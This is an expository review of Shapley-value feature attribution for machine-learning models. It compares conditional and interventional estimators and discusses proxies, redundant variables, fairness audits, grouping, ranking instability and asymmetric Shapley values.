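Regression can estimate the conditional average without random draws. Because the conditional average is the best guess under squared error, the analyst can fit a regression that predicts the model's outputs on the training rows from the known variables only. The analyst can fit one regression per coalition ("separate") or a single one that also takes the list of known variables as an input ("surrogate"). The explained model then runs only on real rows, whereas draws from a normal distribution fitted to the number of children in a household can include impossible values such as 1.7 or −0.4.

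### How well the estimators do

In simulations, researchers can compute the true conditional Shapley values and so measure the errors directly. Aas and colleagues found that KernelSHAP did well when the variables were independent but did worse than all their alternatives when the variables were more strongly correlated.

In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison, covering six classes of method. Methods that assume a particular distribution performed best when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is, the researchers recommend either a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained, such as a forest for a forest. Regressions are often slow to train but then explain each prediction quickly. The reverse is often true of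 methods based on draws, so the choice also depends on how many predictions someone needs to explain.

The true shares are unknown for real data, so estimators are usually scored by the squared difference between each estimated v(S) and the model's actual prediction, averaged over coalitions and rows. This score equals the estimator's error plus an unknown constant that is the same for every method, so it can rank methods but can't show whether the best one is accurate. Jullum and colleagues note a second drawback, that the score measures error in v rather than in the shares, although the two errors rise and fall together in simulations.

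The newest option is TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without further training, which is attractive when there are a thousand regressions to fit. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested it on five real datasets. The scores for four of them are below, and lower is better.

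| Dataset | Variables | Ignoring dependence | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric variables only | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all variables | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

TabPFN came first on three of the five. It took about four minutes on the full abalone data. The previous best method had needed about twelve hours, but it ran on a different kind of processor, so the comparison is loose. TabPFN won only narrowly on the diabetes data, where plain linear regression scored 0.126 in two seconds.

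Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse when the explained model makes sudden jumps, as forests do. That is fair for the fifth dataset, on adult incomes, where TabPFN was a little behind a tree-based method and took three days instead of 35. It seems generous for the wine data, where the best earlier method improved on ignoring dependence by 0.074 and TabPFN by 0.016, about a fifth as much. We can compare these improvements because the unknown constant in the scores cancels when we subtract one score from another. The older method of explaining a forest with forests still did best on the wine data, though it took nine hours.

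TabPFN doesn't reduce the number of coalitions either. Its best results come from a separate pass for each coalition, and the largest dataset in the study has 14 variables. When the researchers gave it the full table and marked the absent variables as missing, it did badly, probably because its training tables rarely had whole columns missing.

People who don't want to build this themselves can use shapr, which offers nine ways of handling dependence, the ranking score, and a rule that stops the computation when the estimates are stable enough. A companion package makes it usable from Python. Jullum and colleagues note that almost all other software computes only interventional values. Conditional values are now practical for small tables, but users still have to choose them deliberately.

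### What better estimates leave in place

Better estimators do reduce the accidental credit that comes from sparse data, and they keep the filled-in values closer to those that really occur. Gnasso adds confidence intervals for each variable's conditional importance over a whole dataset, which measure the remaining uncertainty. When the variables were independent, 95% intervals from samples of 500 rows contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time.

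The intervals are less reliable when variables are closely related, which is when conditional and interventional values differ most. At a correlation of 0.9, they contained the true value only about 70% of the time for the two correlated variables, and larger samples didn't improve this. Gnasso suggests reporting a single importance value for the correlated group, or estimating the uncertainty by resampling.

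The credit for unused variables survives all of this, because it was never an estimation error. In one of Gnasso's simulations the model is 2x1 + x3, and an unused variable x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The term 2x1 has a variance of 4. Knowing x2 removes 0.8² of it, or 2.56, when x1 is still unknown, and nothing once x1 is known, so the true conditional importance of x2 is half of 2.56, which is 1.28. The method declared x2 significant in all 60 runs. An interventional version of the same test, where the true importance is zero, did so in 5% of them. More data and better statistics only make us surer that x2 matters in the conditional sense. (The paper elsewhere describes its results as a valid statement of "model-internal feature use", which this example contradicts.)

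Odd results can occur even when the distribution is known exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y, where the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common and (0, 0) never occurs. Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the conditional share of y is about +16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 guarantees that x = 1, and so a high output, while y = 1 leaves x equally likely to be 0 or 1. The shares are a sensible account of what we learn from y, but a reader who took them as an account of the model would conclude that higher values of y reduce the output.

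Rozenfeld thinks the more basic problem is that conditional values treat correlation as causation. With two variables, the conditional shares equal the average of the shares under two assumptions, that x causes y and that y causes x. In the y² example, x gets all 22.5 points under the first assumption and y gets them all under the second, so each variable's conditional share is 11.25, even if neither causes the other.

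The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than Rozenfeld thinks. Each story corresponds to one order in which the variables can join the game, and a Shapley value averages over those orders. Someone who says only that x = 5 is informative about the output has made no causal claim. The objection does apply to anyone who says that the output is high *because* x is 5, and many people will read an explanation that way. Rozenfeld concludes that interventional values are the better choice, and regards their reliance on unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that analysts can often fix at least partly.

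## Forbidding unused variables from receiving importance

Interventional Shapley values always give an unused variable zero, and the proof takes two lines. Let i be the unused variable and S any coalition without it. Then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) ] − E[ f(x_S, X_i, X_rest) ] = 0,

because the two averages use the same draws of the other absent variables and differ only in the value of i, which never changes the output. Every marginal contribution of i is zero, so its Shapley value is zero too.

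The result holds for any distribution of replacement values, even one unrelated to the data, as Merrick and Taly (2019) state in *The Explanation Game*.

### Changing the form, not the applicant

Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for this property. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the variables stand for in the world. On a loan form, for example, the applicant's real income normally determines what is in the income field, and that field is an input to the model. If a clerk types in a different number, the score may change, but the applicant's real income, age and address stay the same, and so do the other fields.

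Janzing and colleagues therefore treat the known variables as inputs that someone sets by hand, while the rest vary as they usually do. Causal inference writes this kind of setting as "do", to distinguish it from merely observing a value:

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The right-hand side is the interventional average, in which the absent inputs keep their usual relations to each other but lose their relation to the inputs we set.

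The conditional average for one input can include the effects of other inputs. Suppose the local economy affects both incomes and house prices, and the model uses both. Applicants with high incomes then tend to have expensive houses, so their average score partly reflects the effect of house prices. Typing a high income into the form leaves the house price unchanged. To calculate the effect of doing this, we need to know only that the inputs cause the output, not whether income affects house prices, or the reverse, or neither.

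On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong, but the shortcut they used was right. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average, citing Aas and colleagues as an example.

The argument shows what happens when we set an input, but it is less convincing as a proof that "dropping a variable" has to mean this. It is also sensible to ask how well someone could guess the score from income alone, which is not a question about setting inputs.

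The causal claim also applies only to the model's output, not to the outcome in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the familiar example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales input raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that changing an input has a nonzero average effect on the prediction exactly when the variable is a direct cause of the outcome, but only under strong conditions. The model must have learned the true probabilities exactly, the data must faithfully reflect the causal structure, no input can be an effect of the outcome, and no relevant variable can be missing, as the weather is in the ice cream model.

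### Experiments with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues backed their argument with experiments on linear models. They took a variable's correct attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from that benchmark.

They first drew data from normal distributions with random correlations and random coefficients. One version had three variables, one of them unused, and another had ten, three unused. They then used smartphone motion data with 10,299 rows and 561 columns. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four columns at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random row. They computed interventional values with the shap package and conditional values with shapr.

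The interventional values came closer to the correct attributions, and in the normal data they were most precise for the unused variables. This result was guaranteed because, in a linear model, adding a variable to any coalition changes the interventional average by exactly the variable's coefficient times (value minus average). The attribution treated as correct is therefore the interventional Shapley value itself. The only remaining errors come from averaging over a limited number of rows, and unused variables don't have these errors.

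Like the simulations by Aas and colleagues, these experiments can't show which standard is right.

### A biased model that looks half fair

Merrick and Taly make a more intuitive objection to crediting unused variables. In their example, a moving company uses a model to recommend applicants. In the data, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. The model recommends every man and no woman, so its average output is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to divide between the variables.

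All the good lifters are men, so learning that he lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, just as learning his sex does. The conditional shares are 0.05 each for sex and lifting, while the interventional shares are 0.1 for sex and 0 for lifting. Merrick and Taly point out that the model discriminates purely by sex, but the conditional shares make it look as if it relies on skill just as much. Kumar and colleagues write that Merrick and Taly find this kind of indirect credit "paradoxical".

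This is a good objection that complicates the fairness case for conditional values. In the redlining example, credit for an unused variable helps an auditor notice a proxy, but here the same kind of credit makes a discriminatory model look partly merit-based. An auditor can't tell these situations apart from the attributions alone, but can if they know which inputs the model uses.

Interventional values also give an odd result in this example. Suppose the model recommends only men who lift well. Its formula treats the two inputs identically, but for a man who lifts well, sex gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. Most applicants are men, so being a man does little to set him apart from the average. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* counts this kind of result as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, since a value further from its average contributes more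 to an unusual output.

### Comparing with a single case

Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, takes the data distribution out of the calculation. The user chooses one reference case x′, and every absent variable takes its value from that case:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) − f(x′).

The shares then add up to the difference between the two predictions, f(x) − f(x′). The table shows these shares for the model that recommends only men who lift well, again for its output on such a man.

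| Reference case | Proportion of applicants | Share of sex | Share of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row contains the interventional shares. Merrick and Taly prove that an interventional explanation is always the average of the Baseline Shapley explanations over all the reference cases.

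Baseline Shapley also has a uniqueness theorem, and unlike Shapley's it is about the model f and not about a game v that someone has already built. Apart from some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity in the model, the model dummy axiom and three more properties:

- Symmetry: two variables get equal shares if the model treats them alike and they have equal values in the explained case and in the reference.
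- Scale invariance: switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing.
- Demand monotonicity: if raising a variable never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution.

(The paper's final statement of the theorem omits efficiency, but without it the rule that gives every variable zero would qualify too.)

The proof turns the explanation into cost-sharing problems. Scale invariance lets us shift and flip the variables until the reference is zero and no value is negative. Linearity lets us write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each function defines an ordinary cost-sharing problem, for which economists already had a uniqueness theorem.

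The uniqueness result depends on the choice of axioms. If we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, another plausible axiom, the unique method becomes Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the case being explained. Proportionality applies to models that depend only on the sum of their inputs. When the reference is zero, it requires each input's share to be proportional to its value. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. I doubt many people have a strong prior view about which of these is right.

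The theorem also assumes that someone has supplied the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi see this partly as an advantage. A rejected loan applicant can't change her age, so the reference can be someone of the same age, which gives age a share of zero and leaves only things she can act on. They concede that choosing a reference is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no choice is obvious.

Merrick and Taly advise choosing references to fit the question. To explain why an essay got a B+, for example, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. They also show how a careless choice can distort the result. For a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, they explained one person's low score using replacement values spread evenly over each variable's range. Capital gains got a share of −0.79 because nearly all the artificial reference cases had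 some, although this person had none and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. With references from the data, the share was −0.03.

A neutral reference is hard to find for text. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studies a model that classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the model's probability of a negative review from 3% for "plot is fun but brief" to 51% for "practice is fun but brief". This comparison makes "plot" seem to count strongly against a negative classification, but Lu's tests rank it as the second-largest contributor to that classification.

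### Inputs that cannot occur

Even when the reference cases are real, mixing their values with those of the explained case can produce impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which this happens almost every time. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables, and let x3 = x1 × x2 be an extra column an analyst added to help the model. We want to explain the prediction at (1, 2, 2).

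| Variables we set | Variables we draw | The input is possible only if |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1, x2, x3 | always |
| x1 = 1 | x2, x3 | the drawn row also had x1 = 1, or x2 = 0 |
| x2 = 2 | x1, x3 | the drawn row also had x2 = 2, or x1 = 0 |
| x3 = 2 | x1, x2 | the drawn x1 and x2 multiply to 2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 2 | x3 | the drawn x3 is 2 |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 2 | x2 | the drawn x2 is 2 |
| x2 = 2, x3 = 2 | x1 | the drawn x1 is 1 |
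| all three | none | always |

A normal variable has zero probability of hitting any exact value, so six of the eight coalitions use only impossible inputs.

A model that outputs x3 and one that outputs x1 × x2 make the same prediction on every real row. At (1, 2, 2) the interventional shares of x1, x2 and x3 are 0, 0 and 2 for the first model, and 1, 1 and 0 for the second. The difference comes entirely from outputs on impossible inputs, as with the shares of 5.5 and −5 in the earlier two-variable example. Kumar and colleagues add that someone who controls a model can choose its outputs on such inputs to make the explanation misleading.

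### What models do where there are no data

How much this matters in practice depends on how models behave far from their training data. Hooker and Mentch studied this with permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), which they later revised with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the predictions get. It breaks the relations between variables in much the same way as KernelSHAP, though it isn't a Shapley value. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men.

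Hooker and Mentch's main simulation had ten variables, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations.

When all the variables were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them in the same order. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above x3, x4 and x5, which had the same weight as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which had a weight of 1.2. The linear models' rankings didn't change.

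A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was x1 plus noise, x2 had no effect, and the two variables again had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on 200 points each. Near the data, the forests responded almost only to x1. But hardly any points had one variable high and the other low. In these nearly empty corners, each tree took its prediction from one end of the data or the other, depending on where its splits fell, so the forest's output depended on x2 as well. Shuffling x2 moved many points into the corners and made x2 look important. Neural networks had a different problem. When 100 of them were trained on such data, they disagreed with one another much more in the corners than elsewhere.

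This doesn't contradict the two-line proof, which applies only to variables the model doesn't use. The variable x2 has no effect on the outcome, but the forest does use it. Flexible models trained on correlated data rarely leave a variable completely unused.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-variable test. The forest again overrated x1 and x2, but this time the neural network gave them about the same importance as when they were independent. The two papers also define the correct score differently. Hooker and Mentch judge importance by the weights, so they count the linear model's scores as correct. Borgonovo and colleagues credit a variable only for information that the others don't carry, so for them the correct score for x1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, and even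 the linear model's score is too high.

They also computed SHAP values for house prices in Boston, using 506 rows and 13 variables. Their linear regression with interactions between pairs of variables explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. The model valued one house at 6.0 (all prices are in thousands of dollars), and the property tax rate's share of that prediction was 448. The average house was worth about 22.5, so the other shares had to add up to roughly −465. The predictions used to compute the 448 included a price of about −1,000.

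The same analysis found little effect on the neural network and the random forest. For the forest this makes sense, since it predicts by averaging outcomes from the training data and so can't produce a price of −1,000, as a model with products of variables can. We can't judge from a good test score whether the interventional values are reliable, because the test rows contain no impossible houses. It helps to look at the predictions behind an attribution, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, and *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test that measures the extrapolation from shuffling a variable. Other methods keep the interventions close to the data, but have a drawback discussed later.

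### No information about proxies

Assigning zero to unused variables also removes the information that an auditor of redlining wants. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates the effect of learning a variable into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when we put the value into the model and leave the other variables alone. The indirect effect is the change from revising our expectations about those other variables. This effect is always zero in interventional values.

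If a score depends only on postcode, interventional Shapley values give race zero importance, whether race and postcode are unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. The zero is correct in that the formula does not use race, but a lender could present it as evidence that the scores have nothing to do with race, and nothing in the explanation would correct that impression. An auditor who relies on these values has to study the relation between race and postcode separately.

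### When unusual inputs are of interest

Defenders of interventional values reply that people sometimes need to know how a model behaves on unusual inputs. Sarpong and Commey call these values the natural choice for debugging. Janzing and colleagues begin their paper with image classifiers that fail after changes people barely notice, and nobody can study such failures by looking only at typical images.

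In the example with the extra column, suppose a software fault means that x3 no longer equals x1 × x2. The model that outputs x3 makes wrong predictions, while the one that outputs x1 × x2 is unaffected. Their conditional attributions are identical, so a developer comparing attributions would have needed the interventional ones to identify beforehand which model was at risk. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses an experiment on loan applicants to support interventional values for some purposes.

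This seems right, but it justifies interventional values only for a narrower purpose than most people use them for. They average over every mixture of the explained case and the background rows, regardless of which mixtures a fault or a change in the population would produce. A developer who wants to know what happens when x3 fails would learn more by changing x3 and looking at the output. In the Boston example, the share of 448 is useful evidence that the regression gives wild predictions outside its data, but it is a poor answer for a homeowner who asks why the model valued the house at 6.0.

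## Deciding which variables count as players

A lender's model may use five inputs while the lender's files hold two hundred facts about each applicant. Under interventional Shapley values, the other 195 get zero, and adding them as players doesn't change the shares of the five inputs. Under conditional values, any of the 195 can get a share if it carries information about the score. The total to divide stays the same, so each new player's share comes out of the others' shares, and someone has to decide which variables to include.

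### One extra copy

Kumar and colleagues show the problem with a redundant variable. Take the two-player game from the start, f = 2a + 4b + 4ab at (1, 1), where a gets 4 and b gets 6. Suppose the data also contain a column c that always equals b, as when a file records the same income in dollars and in thousands of dollars. Learning c tells us exactly what learning b does, so the conditional game becomes

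v(a) = 2, v(b) = v(c) = v(bc) = 4, v(ab) = v(ac) = v(abc) = 10.

Variable a adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if b or c is already there. With two players it joins first in half of the orders, but with three it does so in only a third. Variable b adds 4 if it joins first, 8 if it joins a alone, and nothing once c is there. The shares are therefore

a: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 14/3,

b: 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 8 = 8/3, and the same for c.

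The model, the input and the prediction are all unchanged, but a now outranks b. Adding the shares of b and c together doesn't repair this, because they come to 16/3 and b alone used to get 6. More copies make it worse:

| Columns equal to b | Share of a | Share of each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.64 | 0.44 | 4.36 |

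The interaction 4ab causes the shift in the total. Without it, a would keep its share of 2 and the copies would split b's 4. If the interaction were −4ab, an extra copy of b would lower a's share from 0 to −2/3.

Even an inexact copy gets a share. If c matches b in a random 90% of rows and the model uses only a and b, the shares at (1, 1, 1) are about 4.53 for a, 3.33 for b and 2.13 for c. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the same dilution in models with many related variables, where informative variables fall in the ranking and less useful independent ones rise.

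### Two audits of the same function

Now let b be a sensitive variable, such as sex, and let c be a non-sensitive one that matches it perfectly. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function would then give different results, even though both calculations are correct. An auditor who lists a and b finds that b accounts for 6 of the 10 points and ranks first. An auditor who also lists c finds that b accounts for 2.67 points and ranks below a.

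If the rule is to investigate any model whose top variable is sensitive, the first audit triggers an investigation and the second doesn't. A firm could reduce the sensitive variable's value by adding more proxies to the list. If an auditor lists only a and c, the report contains no sensitive variable.

### Which copy the model happens to use

Interventional values avoid this problem, but they depend on which variables the fitted model uses, as in the earlier example with x1 and x2. Here the model can use b, c or a mixture of the two. All three models below give the same prediction on every real row.

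| Model | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 4b + 4ab | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2a + 4c + 4ac | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Average of the two models | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The conditional shares are 14/3, 8/3 and 8/3 for all three.

The same happens with variables that are nearly copies of each other. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, x1 and x2 are almost equal, so the models x1 + x2 + x3 and 2x1 + x3 give almost the same predictions. But the interventional Shapley value of x2 is x2 in the first model and zero in the second.

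The fitting method influences which copy gets more credit. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, and each tree fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. Once one copy has explained part of the outcome, the other has less left to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) argues that this concentrates importance on an arbitrary member of a correlated group. Random forests build their trees independently, so they spread the credit more evenly.

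Caraker and colleagues derive that the favored variable in boosted trees should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as its partner, where ρ is the correlation between the two variables. At ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.26. In their own simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the effect seems real but the formula greatly overstates it.

### Making a group one player

The most natural remedy is to treat b and c as one player. The game then has two players again, with v(a) = 2, v(bc) = 4 and v(abc) = 10, and the shares return to 4 for a and 6 for bc.

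*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) develops a method for conditional Shapley values that treats each group of variables as a single player. Grouping also greatly reduces the computation. With 50 variables in five groups, the number of coalitions falls from about a quadrillion to 32. Grouping is useful, for example, when a category such as housing status enters the model as several columns, because people want one share for the whole category.

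Computing a share for a whole group can give a different result from adding up its members' individual shares. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group. In their simulations with linear models, the gap grew as the correlation between variables rose. Products of variables from different groups didn't create a gap when all the variables were independent, but the product 4ab creates one in the example here because b and c are copies.

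Grouping can also remove the need to choose between conditional and interventional values, at least between groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, the two games between groups are identical. They form the groups with a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations. Here a is independent of b and c, so the group of b and c gets 6 under either value function, whichever copy the model uses. In real data, groups are rarely fully independent, so the two games usually agree only approximately.

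Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping variables by meaning or by dependence, but they acknowledge that there is no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings. The choice of grouping matters a lot. If c is grouped with a because both are financial variables, the group {a, c} gets 8 and the sensitive variable b gets 2, whereas b gets 6 when c is grouped with it.

Grouping variables also hides how much each one contributed. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues put thirteen variables into "personal information", including gender, marital status, income and distance to work. For a single mother of four, this group raised the predicted chance of a claim more than her driving record or her car did. The researchers find this unsurprising given her long commute and two children who drive. That may be right, but the group's share doesn't show whether those factors or her gender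 contributed.

The Owen value, one of the methods that Miroshnikov and colleagues study, divides the group's share again among its members. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. In the conditional game it gives 4 to a and 3 each to b and c, which seems better than 14/3, 8/3 and 8/3. But in the interventional game it gives 6 to whichever copy the model uses and 0 to the other, so the original disagreement recurs within the group.

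### Dropping copies or reporting sets

Another remedy is to leave c off the list. If c is an exact copy, this restores the values 4 and 6, but someone still has to choose which copy to keep, and keeping c instead would remove the sensitive variable from the report. One proposal, discussed in the next section, gives all the credit to the causally earlier variable.

When the list replaces a variable the model uses with a near-copy, the shares don't account for all of the prediction. Suppose the model uses b, but the list contains only a and c, where c matches b in 90% of rows. The conditional shares are then 3.6 and 4.8, which total 8.4 and leave 1.6 points unexplained. One could instead drop the redundant variable from the model and retrain it, but Caraker and colleagues note that this changes the predictions and may discard useful information.

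A more radical option is to stop giving each variable its own number. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, look for the smallest sets of variables that explain an outcome. They score a set C by how much more likely the outcome y becomes when we fix the variables in C at their actual values:

score(C) = 1 − log P(y when C is fixed) / log P(y).

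A score of 1 means fixing the variables in the set guarantees the outcome. The method tests single variables first, then pairs, and so on, and stops at the first size where some set scores high enough.

In the running example, a prediction of 10 has probability 1/4. Fixing a or b alone raises this to 1/2, which scores 0.5, and fixing both scores 1. The method would therefore report {a, b} if the model uses b. Adding c to the data doesn't lower that set's score, because the scores don't have to add up to a total. But because the method intervenes on variables, it would report {a, c} if the model used c instead of b.

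This differs from a Shapley value because it identifies which variables are enough for the outcome but doesn't divide the prediction among them. It also requires knowing the causal structure, which is simple for a model, whose inputs cause its output, but much harder for an outcome in the world. The search can take a very long time if only large sets of variables explain the outcome.

### Rankings that change with retraining

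The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues seems to make all of this much worse. It rules out any ranking of correlated variables that is faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. The proof relies on what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two variables j and k in a correlated group, j has the higher importance score in some possible model and k has it in another. A ranking without ties must put one of them first, say j. Stability then requires j above k for the second model too, but faithfulness to that model requires k above j.

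This is correct as long as a ranking can't put two variables each above the other, and the researchers also checked it with the proof checker Lean. But it nearly restates the assumption, as they largely concede in an appendix, because one fixed ranking can't agree with two models that disagree. The interesting question is when models disagree.

They overstate their case when they argue that any correlation above zero is enough for two variables to switch places, provided that training is random and treats the variables alike. Their argument also requires the two variables to be interchangeable in the data, with the same effect on the outcome. In one of their own simulations, two variables with a correlation of 0.95 and effects of 1.5 and 0.5 never switched places. It is less clear how different the effects must be to prevent switching. At a correlation of 0.9 with effects of 1.1 and 0.9,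 the variables switch 48% of the time in one of the paper's tables and never in another.

The instability is large when variables are nearly interchangeable. The main simulation had 20 variables in four groups of five. At a correlation of 0.9, two boosted models trained with different random seeds gave opposite orders for two variables in the same group 48% of the time, and for variables in different groups less than 2% of the time. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 also switched order 48% of the time.

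Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 datasets and called a dataset unstable if *any* correlated pair of variables switched order in more than 10% of the models. By this test, 68% of the datasets were unstable. Datasets with more variables have more chances to fail, and 93% of those with 20 or more variables did, compared with 35% of those with fewer than 20. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets where the most important variable changes, but the survey didn't measure that.

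They also conclude that conditional values don't solve the problem when two variables have equal effects. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it used the shap package's interventional mode, as they acknowledge. Exact copies always tie under conditional values, so their order can't switch. Near-copies may switch, but their shares are almost equal, so their order matters little. Counting switches treats a reversal of 3.01 versus 2.99 the same as a reversal of 6 versus 0.

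Caraker and colleagues call a single-model fairness audit a "coin flip" when a proxy and a legitimate variable are highly correlated and about equally important. The two audits above disagreed about one fixed function, but here each auditor may be right about a different model, because one model relies on the proxy and the other doesn't. This disagreement is a serious problem for an audit of the lending process, but it isn't an error in an audit of the model the lender uses.

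The researchers' remedy, DASH, averages over retrained models. With 25 models, it brought switches within groups below 1% in the main simulation, but the rate for the two tumor measures was still 30%. That rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so this may just mean that there was only one such average to take. Their formula puts the number of models needed at about 120.

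Averaging scores across models also changes what the explanation is about. In a simulated lending process with five correlated income variables, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging the scores gives each applicant a stable reason, but the lender used only one of those models to reject her, and that model may hardly use the variable given as the reason.

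## Adding causal knowledge or changing the rule of division

When two variables always agree, the data can't show which of them deserves the credit for a prediction. Several researchers have therefore added outside information, usually about what causes what, and others have changed how the credit is divided. For exact copies, no method can satisfy efficiency, give unused variables zero credit and ignore the model's output on impossible inputs all at once, so each of these approaches must lack at least one of those properties.

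We can compare the repairs on a small example. The model is f = x1, where x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. At (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so we divide the difference of 1/2 between the two variables. The conditional Shapley values are 1/4 for each variable, while the interventional values are 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

### Letting causes join first

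Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom. A variable's share is still an average of its marginal contributions, but the orders no longer count equally:

φ(i) = the sum, over all orders, of w(order) × ( v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i) ),

where the weights w add up to 1. Any such weights preserve efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function, and their main proposal gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects and no weight to the rest.

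In the test case, whichever variable joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. If x1 causes x2, then x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. If x2 causes x1, the unused x2 gets 1/2 and x1, the only variable in the model, gets 0. If the two share a common cause, neither has to come first, so each gets 1/4.

The argument for dropping symmetry is that it forces equal shares on two variables that determine each other, even when we know that one produced the other. But the new rule only partly undoes the effect of adding a copy. In the earlier game, a got 4 and b got 6 until c, a copy of b, was added. If b causes c, only the three orders with b before c remain, and a comes after b in two of them. The shares are then 14/3 for a, 16/3 for b and 0 for c, so adding c still moves 2/3 from b to a.

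Frye and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy, because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

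To test for discrimination, they put the sensitive variable late in the order. They simulated two sets of university admissions in which women applied more often than men to the more competitive department. In the first, this difference in applications fully explained why 62% of men and only 38% of women got in. In the second, men at the university also recommended male applicants, and the data didn't record the recommendations. With department placed before gender, gender got a share of zero in the first set and a clearly nonzero share in the second.

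This is a useful test, but the order depends on a moral judgment that choice of department is a legitimate reason for unequal admission rates. An auditor who thought the university was steering women toward the competitive department would put gender first, and would find a nonzero share for gender in both cases.

The order can also create a pattern that isn't in the data. Frye and colleagues explained a model that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, taking the 178 time steps in their natural order. The asymmetric shares fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the ordinary shares varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The later steps add little once the first 25 are known. But each recording starts at an arbitrary point in continuous activity, so its first steps aren't special, and reversing the order would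 presumably have moved the importance to the end.

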